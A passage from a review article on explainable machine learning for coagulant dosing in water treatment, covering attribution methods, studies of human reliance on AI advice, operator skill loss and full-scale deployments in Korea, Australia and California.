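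Someone also has to decide how closely a copy must match the model. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, and that the credits it assigns to inputs may not add up to the prediction. Nasir and Li applied both methods to models of a Milwaukee wastewater plant and report that the two identified some of the same influential inputs. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

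### Curves and maps

A response curve is simpler than either method. The software changes one input in steps, holds the others constant and plots the model's output. If the model takes the dose as an input and predicts settled turbidity, the curve shows the predicted turbidity at each dose.

Gonzales Medina and colleagues built such a model from 2,556 jar tests. Their software plots its predictions as curves that show the dose of alum or polyaluminium chloride needed to bring settled water below 2 NTU at each level of raw turbidity. Separate curves cover different amounts of polymer, a chemical that helps floc grow. An operator can use them like the dosing chart on the control-room wall. The model accounted for 92% of the variation in its training data and 76% in data held back for validation. The researchers consider it reliable only below 150 NTU, but the river reaches 500 to 3,600 NTU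 in January and February.

Alansari (2021), in *A Comprehensive Study of Drinking Water Coagulation with Aluminum Sulfate*, extended the idea to two dimensions. The study used 16 artificial waters with high or low levels of organic carbon, turbidity, alkalinity and SUVA, which indicates the type of organic matter. Alansari treated each water with 102 combinations of alum dose and pH, filtered the results, and trained a small neural network on 14 of the waters. For a new water, the network predicts how much turbidity treatment will remove at any dose and pH. The software then draws a contour map with pH on one axis, dose on the other, and lines joining points of equal removal.

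The map shows an operator whether the current dose is well inside the region of good removal or close to its edge, and whether changing the dose or the pH would help more. On the one water reserved for the final test, the network correctly placed a steep boundary between poor and good removal at pH 6.0. It also found a small area where less than 10 mg/L of alum was enough. It slightly overestimated removal above pH 7.5 at doses over 30 mg/L, so an operator working in that range would get slightly dirtier water than the map predicted.

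Alansari also compared predictions with records from nine plants in North Carolina, in warm and cold conditions. In the 13 cases that resembled the training data, predicted removal was within 1.4 percentage points of the actual figure. An error of that size can still put the predicted turbidity on the wrong side of the US limit of 0.3 NTU. At one plant with raw water at 32 NTU, the actual removal of 99.9% left about 0.03 NTU, while the predicted 98.5% would have left 0.48 NTU.

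The other five cases were further from the training data, and some predictions were badly wrong. For raw water at 260 NTU, the network predicted that treatment would remove less than 1% of the turbidity, but the plant removed 99.9%. The software could draw an equally neat map for that water. Each comparison tested only one point on a map, and Alansari acknowledges that checking a whole map would take 17 jar tests.

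### When turbidity and flow rise together

Rain raises a river's flow, turbidity and colour at the same time, so SHAP's two ways of leaving out an input give different answers. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways agree only when the inputs are independent.

A hypothetical model sets the dose from turbidity alone. It recommends 30 mg/L today, against a baseline of 20 mg/L. Flow is also high today, and on past days with similar flow the model recommended 29 mg/L on average, because turbidity was usually high too. The conditional variant of SHAP averages over those days when it considers flow without turbidity. If it adds turbidity first, it attributes 10 mg/L to turbidity and none to flow. If it adds flow first, it attributes 9 mg/L to flow and 1 mg/L to turbidity. Averaging the two orders gives turbidity 5.5 mg/L and flow 4.5 mg/L, although the model never uses flow. An operator who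 doubted the dose might waste time checking the flow meter.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in real data. They trained a model to predict deaths from four measurements in a US health survey, and the conditional variant still gave credit to body mass index, which was not one of the four.

The interventional variant breaks the link between the inputs and would give all 10 mg/L to turbidity. This requires running the model on combinations such as a storm's turbidity with the flow of a dry week in July. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how many such combinations fall well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. If a model uses both inputs, its responses to combinations that never occur would affect the credit each input gets under real conditions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based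 explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both variants have serious problems.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional variants should depend on the purpose. They used each variant to rank a loan model's inputs, then set the inputs to their average values, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. An operator who asks why the model raised the dose is asking about the model, so the interventional variant is usually the better choice. The conditional variant suits a researcher who wants to learn which measurements carry information about the dose.

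Developers often remove near-duplicate inputs before training. Gonzales Medina and colleagues dropped dissolved solids and hardness, and Nasir and Li dropped one of two flow measurements with a correlation of 0.9. The resulting chart has fewer bars, but the bar for a remaining input also reflects the variables correlated with it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies state the assumptions behind their attributions. A label on the operator's screen could state the most important of these assumptions.

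### A good explanation of a bad dose

When a model predicts the dose directly, SHAP divides that dose among the model's inputs without reference to the treated water. If the model recommends 30 mg/L and the river water needs 36, the contributions in the SHAP chart still add up to 30 and may look reasonable. If the model learned from past doses, the chart reflects the operators' habits. In the Korean linear model, for instance, SHAP would often attribute most of the recommended dose to yesterday's dose.

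An operator also cannot use the credits to predict what a different dose would do. Suppose a model that does take the dose as an input predicts settled water 0.8 NTU clearer than average, and 0.6 NTU of that is credited to the dose. This credit only compares today's dose with the plant's usual doses, so it does not show that more coagulant would make the water clearer still. Today's dose may already be the best one, and another 5 mg/L could reverse the particles' charge and make the water cloudier. According to Sarpong and Commey, confusing attribution with cause and effect is a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

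Faulty sensors are a related problem. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes the true properties of an object from the values that reach the algorithm. SHAP works only with the values. If a film on the turbidity meter makes clear water read 60 NTU during light rain, the model raises the dose and the SHAP chart correctly attributes the increase to turbidity. The chart would look the same in a real storm. A colour reading that jumps on a dry day is easier to catch, because the explanation conflicts with what the operator can see outside. SHAP can help an operator who already suspects a fault find the right instrument, but it may reassure one who has no reason to suspect a fault.

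### Can chemistry or causal methods fix this?

Developers can check explanations against known chemistry before the model goes into service. Alansari did something similar by doubling the SUVA in the network's input. The region of good removal spread towards lower doses and lower pH, as it had in the jar tests. A check like this would expose a model that lowered the dose as organic matter increased. Developers can also use chemistry earlier, when they choose the model's inputs. *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning* cites a model of trihalomethanes, which are by-products of chlorination. The model's R² rose from 0.92 to 0.97 when it included SUVA.

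Such checks are weak because people can find a chemical reason for almost any result. In a linear regression on the Peruvian data, each extra degree of water temperature raised predicted settled turbidity by 0.067 NTU. Coagulants generally work worse in cold water, so the opposite sign would be less surprising. Gonzales Medina and colleagues suggest that temperature affects the speed of coagulation and flocculation. The coefficient may also partly reflect the southern summer, when the water is warm and the river is dirtiest. A plausible explanation for a coefficient or a SHAP bar is therefore weak evidence unless someone predicted the result in advance or checked it with jar tests.

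Causal methods are meant to distinguish influence from coincidence. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* suggests using knowledge of cause and effect in the calculation. For a river, that could mean specifying that rain raises both flow and turbidity. A wastewater study, *Knowledge-infused hierarchical causal inference framework for decoding sludge settleability* (2026), also derives operating ranges, such as a minimum concentration of solids to maintain at high temperatures. Staff can act on a range more easily than on a list of how much each input contributed to a prediction. But these methods depend on the assumed causes being right, and if the developer's causal diagram omits alkalinity, the advice will not account for it.

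For dosing, the most practical response is probably to show what the model expects at other doses (counterfactuals). A screen might show predicted settled-water turbidity of 1.9 NTU at 24 mg/L, 1.2 at 28 and 1.1 at 34. The operator can see that the last 6 mg/L should barely lower turbidity, and can test all three doses in one set of jars. This requires a model that predicts the result of a dose, as the Peruvian and North Carolina models do.

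### Have working operators seen these explanations?

None of these dosing studies appears to have tested its explanations on working operators. Gonzales Medina and colleagues ran trials from March to August 2023. They reported how close the predicted doses were to those used in the field, but not how staff reacted to the curves.

The nearest evidence comes from other industries. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* describes prototypes developed between 2022 and 2025 for users including operators in pulp mills, mineral processing and power plants. In some of these processes, as in coagulation, a change takes hours to show its effect. Operators found a display of current sensor trends more useful than a list of the available models and their predictions. They valued comparisons with similar situations in the past, although old trends drawn over current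 data confused some of them. Some operators understood the shaded bands showing forecast uncertainty better than others did.

The project found that rankings of inputs fit poorly with how operators think, because the rankings often reflect correlations and operators reason about causes. It also found that operators, unlike developers, often do not distinguish a model from its explanation. At a water plant, such an operator might take a sensible-looking SHAP chart as a sign that the dose was right.

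## Does an explanation help people rely on a model when they should?

An operator who takes a sensible-looking chart as a sign that the dose is right will probably trust the model more. Supporters of explanations often want this, and the *EXPLAIN guidebook*, written for process industries, warns that operators may hesitate to rely on AI they cannot understand. But more trust helps only if the model is reliable. In several controlled experiments, explanations made people agree with a model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Most participants were not trained operators. The few field studies from treatment plants and paper mills recorded what operators thought of the advice, or how often they accepted it, but not how often they were right to accept it.

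### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the model's dose go to the pump. An operator can trust a model but not rely on it because they have no time to set it up, or may doubt it and accept its dose anyway because three other alarms are sounding.

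Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Lee and See use "misuse" for following a model when it is wrong and "disuse" for overriding it when it is right.

| | Operator follows | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Disuse: the plant loses good advice |
| Model is wrong | Misuse: a bad dose reaches the water | Appropriate reliance |

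More trust moves an operator towards the left-hand column in both rows. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad. When the operator overrides one, the operator's own dose is good four times out of five. The plant then adds a persuasive chart to the screen, and the operator overrides less often.

| | Before the chart | After the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed | 80 | 85 |
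| Bad recommendations followed | 5 | 10 |
| Overrides | 15 | 5 |
| Overrides that gave a good dose | 12 | 4 |
| Good doses in total | 92 | 89 |

The water is now worse, and the plant would have done slightly better by sending every recommendation straight to the pump. The result would still count as a success in a survey, because the operator now follows 95 recommendations instead of 85. The loss is three doses in 100, but it could matter more than that if the bad recommendations are underdoses during storms.

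The operator in this example needs trust that varies with the conditions, which Lee and See call temporal specificity. An operator who trusts the model equally in a dry July and in a flood may have the right amount of trust on average but still follow the model when they shouldn't.

### Do people catch more errors when they can read the model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. All versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

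People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque eight-feature model, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In another test, the model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms too high, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see that coefficient corrected the prediction less than those who could not. The result was the same when prices were scaled down to typical American levels. A less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, gave less consistent results.

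Information overload may explain this. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the readable model essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price before learning there was a model. Those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's errors better than participants had in the earlier experiments.

These results weaken the argument that an operator with the Irish colour-and-turbidity equation would trace a sudden jump in dose to a dirty colour meter. An operator who suspected a fault could use the equation to trace it, but the participants had no reason to suspect one, and the coefficients may have distracted them from the apartment itself. A dosing screen could easily use both remedies by flagging unusual water and asking operators to enter their own dose before it shows the model's.

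### Explanations and joint accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations used an AI that was much more accurate than the people. An explanation could therefore raise people's scores simply by persuading them to accept the AI's answers, and the AI alone would have scored higher still.

The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant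 difference.

Although the averages were similar, explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and the logic questions raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes themselves and may have learned to rely on the AI less.

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found a similar pattern among 175 adults who identified animals and compared the sizes of crowds with a model's advice. Some watched short videos about the model's design, its training data, its accuracy or its output for the question at hand. Each kind of information made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants followed wrong advice even on questions that people usually got right without help, and even when the model's output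 showed low confidence.

However, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found evidence that explanations help people perform better when they work with AI. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, they point out that people find it hard to validate a prediction when they cannot see where it came from. If that is the main difficulty, an explanation should help most when it points to something the person can check quickly. For example, a chart that attributes a high dose to the water's colour gives the operator something to check, unlike one that attributes it to the month.

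*Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a different kind of explanation. Participants controlled a changing process, which is closer to running a plant than judging reviews is. The researchers told some of them about a specific weakness of the AI, which improved their joint performance with it. For a dosing model, the equivalent might be a single sentence on the screen: "This model recommends too little coagulant when turbidity rises by more than 20 NTU an hour." Such a warning could be written even for a completely opaque model, but somebody would have to test the model thoroughly enough to find the weakness.

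### Would the model do better alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference.

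Whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone mattered much more. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice about it.

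If this applies to dosing, advisory mode would work best where operators are already better than the model, and would lose some of the model's accuracy where they are not. But the model could be better on ordinary days and an experienced operator better in a flood, when the model has little data to go on. The plant could then decide in advance which of them handles which conditions. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. Their pooled result favoured combining human and model by 0.22 standard deviations, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

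There are two reasons not to read the overall result as a case for removing the operator. First, the comparison is with whichever of the operator and the model proved better in hindsight, and a utility may not know which that is without a long trial. Second, the experiments mostly measured average performance, and a water plant might reasonably give up some accuracy on ordinary days to have someone present who can prevent one disastrous dose.

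### Who took part, and are operators different?

Licensed operators could be better or worse than the online workers at judging when to rely on a model. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about 17 seconds on each beer review and learned at once whether they were right. Operators may wait hours for settled water to show the effect of a dose, so they get far fewer chances to learn when the model fails. But they also know their river, can check advice against instruments and jar tests, and can lose their certificates.

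Expertise does not seem to reliably protect people from misjudging when to rely on a model. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists radiologists and expert baggage screeners among the people who did worse with AI than the AI did alone. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

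Even studies set in control rooms often use students. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated a formaldehyde plant and compared four groups of 23 people, one of which had AI support. The participants were mainly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and their average age was 25.

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), working seafarers tried an assistant in two traffic scenarios. They rated its output easy to understand, at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but their median rating for whether it would change their decision was only 2. A clear explanation therefore did not produce much reliance. Nobody can say whether the seafarers were too cautious without knowing how often their own decisions were better than the assistant's.

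Conditions probably affect reliance as much as personality or training does. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, cites earlier research that links over-reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. An operator using a detailed explanatory chart during a storm would face both.

### What operators say and do at working plants

The closest match to a coagulant adviser in this literature is an AI service at a cardboard factory's wastewater plant. *Intelligent Process Control* (2025) describes the service, which gave operators an overview of the process and suggested chemical doses. After interviewing the operators and giving them a questionnaire, the researchers saw potential in the service but concluded that it needed to make better use of what experienced operators know. The study reports the operators' experience of the service but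 does not measure whether they followed the right suggestions.

For *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) interviewed six operators at a paper mill and observed another at a second site. Four operators then tried a prototype that forecast pulp brightness to help them decide when to start bleaching. The decision resembles coagulant dosing. In a scenario based on the interviews, operators start bleaching early because starting late costs much more, so they use more chemical than necessary.

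The operators wanted to see which measurements the forecast used. One hoped to check that it took "the right parameters into account", as the operator would. But all four who tried the prototype said trust would depend on how well the system performed over time. Another operator said staff had removed an earlier predictive system because its forecasts were inaccurate. Most operators also valued a screen that compared past forecasts with what happened. One interviewed operator objected that conditions always change, so a good record could create a false sense of security, a concern that also applies to rivers.

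The prototype showed a confidence figure of 42% and a blurred band around the forecast. Most operators read the figure as the chance that the forecast would be right, but they wanted to know why it was low. One operator could not interpret the band and doubted any system that used the mill's poorly calibrated sensors, a problem that no explanation of the model would fix. An operator with little experience of the process expected to have to rely on the system, but such operators are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

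*Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, published in Wastewater Digest, reports real decisions by operators, who accept or decline recommendations on their phones or tablets. Two engineers at Jacobs, a firm with an interest in the technology's success, wrote it. At a plant in Rhode Island, operators initially accepted about 40% of recommendations for ferric chloride, and the dose still fell by 15%. Acceptance rose above 70% for a polymer in Vancouver, Washington. In Pima County, Arizona, it was 90% for air blower settings and nearly 100% for chlorine doses.

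The engineers credit recommendations that operators can trace to the plant's own history, the freedom to decline them, and regular contact with the people who built the model. They do not compare plants with and without explanations, so nobody can tell how much traceability contributed. At the Woodland Davis Clean Water Agency in California, operators asked to choose the system's goal. They can set a target turbidity or the volume of water each filter treats before it needs cleaning, without having to understand the calculation.

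An acceptance rate is a poor measure of appropriate reliance. An operator who accepts 100% of recommendations may have an excellent model or may have stopped checking. Pima County's perfect record of permit compliance suggests that its accepted chlorine doses were adequate, but it doesn't show what operators would do if the model recommended a bad one. A plant would need to know how often operators accept good recommendations and how often they accept bad ones.

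### Is a good record enough?

The Swedish operators' interest in past performance fits the more radical argument in *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen treats trust as an expectation that a model will meet a "contract", meaning a stated standard on a stated kind of input. A dosing contract might require settled water to stay below 2 NTU whenever the river is below 100 NTU. On this view, trust depends on how the model behaves, and anyone who can run it on whatever inputs they like can find that out without seeing inside. Doctors, for example, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

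Reading the model is also not enough in most real cases. Programmers test complicated software even though they can read every line, and new drugs have to go through trials however convincing the theory behind them. The Korean dosing equation is readable, but it needs testing too. Running a dosing model only produces a number in mg/L, so testing it also requires someone to add that dose to the water in a jar or a clarifier and see what happens.

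The best reply is that when the river is dirtier than anything in the plant's records, the operator has to infer how the model will behave. Knowing that the model ignores alkalinity could then be more useful than a record of a thousand successful days. Shen partly agrees, writing that interpretability can help when data are scarce or the contract is vague. Lee and See offer another reason. They distinguish trust based on a system's performance, on how it works, and on what its designers built it for, and argue that trust with only one of these bases tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only the model's record might abandon a good model after one bad night. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) likewise write that trust begins with an accurate mental model that lets an operator understand and predict a system's behaviour.

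This reply establishes that operators need to know a model's limits, but not that they need to read its equation. They could learn the same limits from a list of known failures, or by entering low alkalinity and high turbidity during a quiet period and seeing what the model recommends. The Swedish prototype had a panel for such tests, and operators said it helped them understand the forecasts. In the apartment experiments, reading the coefficients made people worse at handling the most unusual case, yet the reply depends on interpretability helping in such cases.

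### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead an operator to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Shen mentions Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, whose pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter failed. A fouled turbidity meter could mislead a dosing model in much the same way.

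Hiring naturally suspicious operators might not help. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence. Plants can instead make checking part of the job, for instance by requiring a jar test whenever the recommended dose changes sharply.

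### How operators lose skill, and what manual dosing would preserve

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that better models can make worse. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators the situations that are too difficult to automate, which are usually the hardest. Operators then need more skill than usual but have had less practice. The rest of the time, their main task is to watch a system that rarely fails, which people are bad at.

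A dosing model that handles every ordinary day and hands control to operators when turbidity passes 150 NTU would create this situation. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* reports the same trade-off. More automation reduced operators' mental workload, but also their ability to respond quickly and accurately to unusual situations.

Explanations might slow the loss of skill by teaching operators why the dose changes, but they can also teach the wrong reasons. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 participants, the AI sometimes gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation. Participants picked up faulty reasoning and had poorer knowledge of how to do the task once they no longer had the AI. At a water plant, a chart that attributes a dose to conductance when it actually depends on alkalinity might do similar harm, even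 if every dose was right.

People in the industry disagree about whether models preserve operators' knowledge. The Jacobs engineers argue that a model trained on decades of plant records keeps veterans' knowledge after they retire. Karl (2026), in *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, writes that records hold the numbers but not the reasons for them. Karl, who runs a company that sells software for capturing such knowledge, recalls a tank that overflowed in 2003 after a level sensor drifted. The people who knew the correct operating levels had left, and engineers needed more than six weeks to work out a single setting. An opaque dosing model has the same weakness as the records, because it can reproduce a retired operator's doses without showing what the operator was looking at.

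Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue for paying more attention to what people learn when they work with AI. For coagulation, the most direct way for operators to keep learning is to go on setting doses by hand. Jar tests give them practice in choosing a sensible range of doses and judging floc by eye. Adjusting the pump and waiting for the result reminds them how long the plant takes to respond, so they are less likely in a storm to change a dose that is already right. When they treat low-alkalinity water, they learn to recognise when the plant needs lime instead of more alum. Since real floods are rare, they could practise on jars of raw water with added clay.

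Operators could also write down the dose they would choose before they see the model's, even on days when the model controls the pump. A jar test could then show which dose was closer to the best one. Over a year, these records would show under which water conditions operators should override the model, and whether their own judgement was getting worse.

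## What has happened at plants where machine learning sets or recommends the dose?

Several utilities use machine learning to dose coagulant at full scale. K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, lets it set doses automatically at more than 40 plants, and did so before operators could easily check the reasons for a dose. At other plants, models only recommend doses. Nearly all the published accounts come from the organisations that run the plants or develop the software, so the savings that owners claim are less certain than the fact that the systems are running.

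### A neural network with rules beside it

One of the two parts of the system in *Hybrid data and knowledge driven approach for determining coagulant dosing*, which ran at a Chinese plant in 2023, uses a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that processes measurements in time order and carries information forward from each step. A local attention mechanism gives extra weight to the recent steps most relevant to the current prediction. This design suits coagulation because the turbidity of water leaving a settling tank may depend on a dose added two hours earlier.

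The researchers use this design to predict both the dose the water needs and the resulting turbidity. The predicted dose provides feed-forward control. The predicted turbidity helps with feedback, because the controller can correct the dose before badly dosed water reaches the outlet.

The second part is an expert system, a set of if-then rules that encode operating knowledge. For example, a rule might raise the dose by 2 mg/L if settled turbidity stays above its target for half an hour. Operators can read rules like this but cannot follow the network. How much of the system they can follow depends on which part takes priority when the two disagree. The study's abstract does not specify which part does, which plant was involved, or who can override a dose.

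The plant's average coagulant dose fell by 7.83 mg/L (27.96%), from about 28 mg/L in 2021 to about 20 mg/L in 2023. The coefficient of variation of the treated water's turbidity, which is the spread of the readings divided by their average, fell by 5.58%. The water didn't necessarily improve, because the coefficient would fall by about as much if average turbidity rose from 1.00 to 1.06 NTU and the spread stayed at 0.20 NTU.

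### Did the model or the river save the coagulant?

Comparing whole years removes seasonal differences, but river conditions also vary from year to year. Suppose a plant needs 50 mg/L on stormy days and 24 mg/L on all others. A year with 60 stormy days averages 28.3 mg/L and a year with 20 averages 25.4 mg/L, which is 10% lower with no change in how the plant chooses the dose. A new coagulant product or a less strict turbidity target could also lower the average.

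The network's accuracy is another reason to doubt that it alone cut doses by 28%. Its predicted doses had an average error of 1.61%. If the researchers measured that error against doses that operators had chosen, the network closely copied those doses and probably did too little to explain the whole cut. The rest would have to come from the feedback, the rules, a new target or cleaner water.

Comparing days with similar raw water would be a fairer test. Better still, the model and the operators could set the dose in alternate weeks, or each could control one of two parallel treatment lines.

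Some other reported savings are smaller. *Successful prediction for coagulant dosage and effluent turbidity of a coagulation process* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a 10% cut in a plant's coagulant costs from combining a simpler recurrent network with a random forest. In Norway, Liu (2016) adapted a wastewater dosing system for drinking water. The system uses several water measurements and saved up to 10% compared with flow-paced dosing. The Taiwanese jar-test system, however, saved slightly more than the Chinese one.

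### How K-water automated dosing

K-water first applied AI to chemical dosing in 2019–2020, at its Hwaseong plant near Seoul, according to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a presentation by a K-water employee (Shin, 2025). A pilot covering more of the plant ran from January 2021 to April 2022. By 2024, K-water had extended the system to 43 plants.

According to Shin, the system first uses temperature, pH, turbidity and conductivity to sort the raw water into one of ten types, such as normal water, high turbidity, heavy rainfall or excessive algae. A regression model then predicts the coagulant dose, and the system sets the pump accordingly. The system repeats its analysis every one to five minutes and corrects the dose using measured water quality. K-water builds its models from one to three years of operating and experimental data.

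Some of this could be transparent to operators. Shin lists both linear and non-linear regression for dosing, and an operator who could see the water type would at least know when the heavy-rainfall model was in use. But K-water's models for its various processes also include random forests and other large tree ensembles, which are opaque.

K-water argues for automation partly on the grounds of speed. Shin says that operators take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. In the storm described earlier, a system that recalculated every five minutes could have raised the dose almost as soon as the river changed, but the quality of its first response would have depended on how well it modeled dirty water.

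Kim, Kang and Jung (2021) describe a similar design in *K-means 알고리즘과 GBR 알고리즘을 이용한 정수장 응집제 투입률 결정 기법*. They grouped the data and trained an ensemble of decision trees on operators' past decisions. When they applied the model to real dosing, the turbidity of the settled water stayed close to the target. A model that copies operators can therefore be good enough to run a plant, at least in the conditions of that trial.

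### What could K-water's operators see and override?

Staff from several Asian water utilities visited Hwaseong in October 2024. The conference report by their training network, A1-HRD (2025), describes human involvement in the AI's chemical dosing as minimal. The plant, which can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, still had 25 employees, who worked two shifts in teams of four. Blue Dot Network, an infrastructure certification scheme, goes further on its page *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, claiming that the system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". None of these accounts explains when an operator may override a dose or how often anyone has done so.

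There is better evidence about whether operators could understand the AI's decisions. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026), an article on the news site ZDNet Korea, reports that K-water was running autonomous AI at 44 plants, but that operators could not easily check the basis for its decisions. It also reports that the software company MakinaRocks had won a contract to pilot explanation methods and a language model that can consult operating data and internal documents. The pilot is on a network with no internet connection.

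The article appeared in June 2026, four years after the Hwaseong pilot ended. K-water had therefore not required easily accessible explanations for closed-loop control, even across dozens of plants. The vendor sells explanations, so it has a reason to emphasise that they were missing, but K-water's purchase suggests that K-water also thinks they would be useful.

Other plants are adopting automatic dosing. The city of Daejeon planned to put an AI-based system into full operation at its Wolpyeong plant in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. K-water exported its technology to Ho Chi Minh City in April 2026. In October it signed a contract for a Hanoi plant that can produce 300,000 cubic metres a day, according to 주 (2026), in *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*. The Hanoi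 system will predict and control both coagulant and chlorine doses, but it is too early for results.

K-water is also leading work on an international standard for designing and evaluating AI-run plants. The draft passed a formal vote in 2026, and the standard could be published in 2027. It might give buyers a common way to test these systems. However, Shin's slides list a target of ten patents related to the standard by 2028, so K-water has a commercial interest in its contents.

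### Ten plants where operators kept the decision

In 2019 TRILITY, an Australian company that operates water plants, introduced a dosing model called ChemDose+ at ten plants in South Australia that produce between 4 and 90 million litres a day. The model recommends an alum dose, but the operator sets it. Braun, Ireland and Klaric (2020) describe the project from the developers' perspective in *Hybrid machine learning process improves operations in South Australian trial*.

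The operator sees a graph that plots the recommended dose and the dose in use as separate lines. A coloured band around the recommendation runs from a low prediction to a high one. The same display shows plant readings and laboratory results, because the developers wanted any change in the recommendation to be obviously connected to a change in the water. The model is an ensemble, so operators probably can't follow its calculation, but they can see, for example, that the recommended dose rose with the water's colour that morning.

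TRILITY researched and developed its model from 2016 to 2018. When it introduced the model, it first showed operators how the output would have varied over long periods in the past, including extreme events. One such event in the region was the flood that began in 2016, during which dissolved organic carbon exceeded 25 mg/L. The training then moved on to using the model for daily decisions. The developers also pointed out that the recommendations drew on operators' own past choices.

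Operators changed the alum dose 56% more often in the twelve months after the launch than in the twelve months before. They responded sooner and to smaller changes in the water, and many used the model between regular jar tests. Their doses moved closer to the model's recommendations.

Braun and colleagues interpret this as growing acceptance, which is plausible, but managers could see how far each plant's dosing was from the model's recommendation. The company encouraged plants to compete on performance and prompted those far from the recommendation to review their dosing, though they did not have to change it. Some operators may have followed the model more closely to look good in the comparison. If the developers also retrained the model on recent decisions, its recommendations may have become closer to what operators were already choosing.

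TRILITY checked the turbidity at the end of each filter run to make sure that following the model did no harm. Trihalomethanes, which are by-products of chlorination, were 46% lower on average in the period starting in April 2018 than in a drought from 2004 to 2010. But the model went into use more than a year after that period began, so other improvements must account for at least part of the fall.

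### Dashboards in California and Texas

At the Woodland-Davis plant in California, where operators had asked to choose the system's goal, the software uses predictions of settled turbidity to look for a cheaper dose. *Machine Learning in Water Coagulation Optimization*, a presentation by Diakubama from the engineering firm Jacobs, shows an example of the web dashboard, with an actual dose of 22.0 mg/L and a recommended dose of 21.5 mg/L. Predicted turbidity is 1.6 NTU and actual is 1.5 NTU.

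This screen shows the operator how well the model has just predicted the turbidity, but not why it recommends 21.5 mg/L. In tests on the plant's data, the model's average error was 0.18 NTU, and it missed 20% of turbidity spikes.

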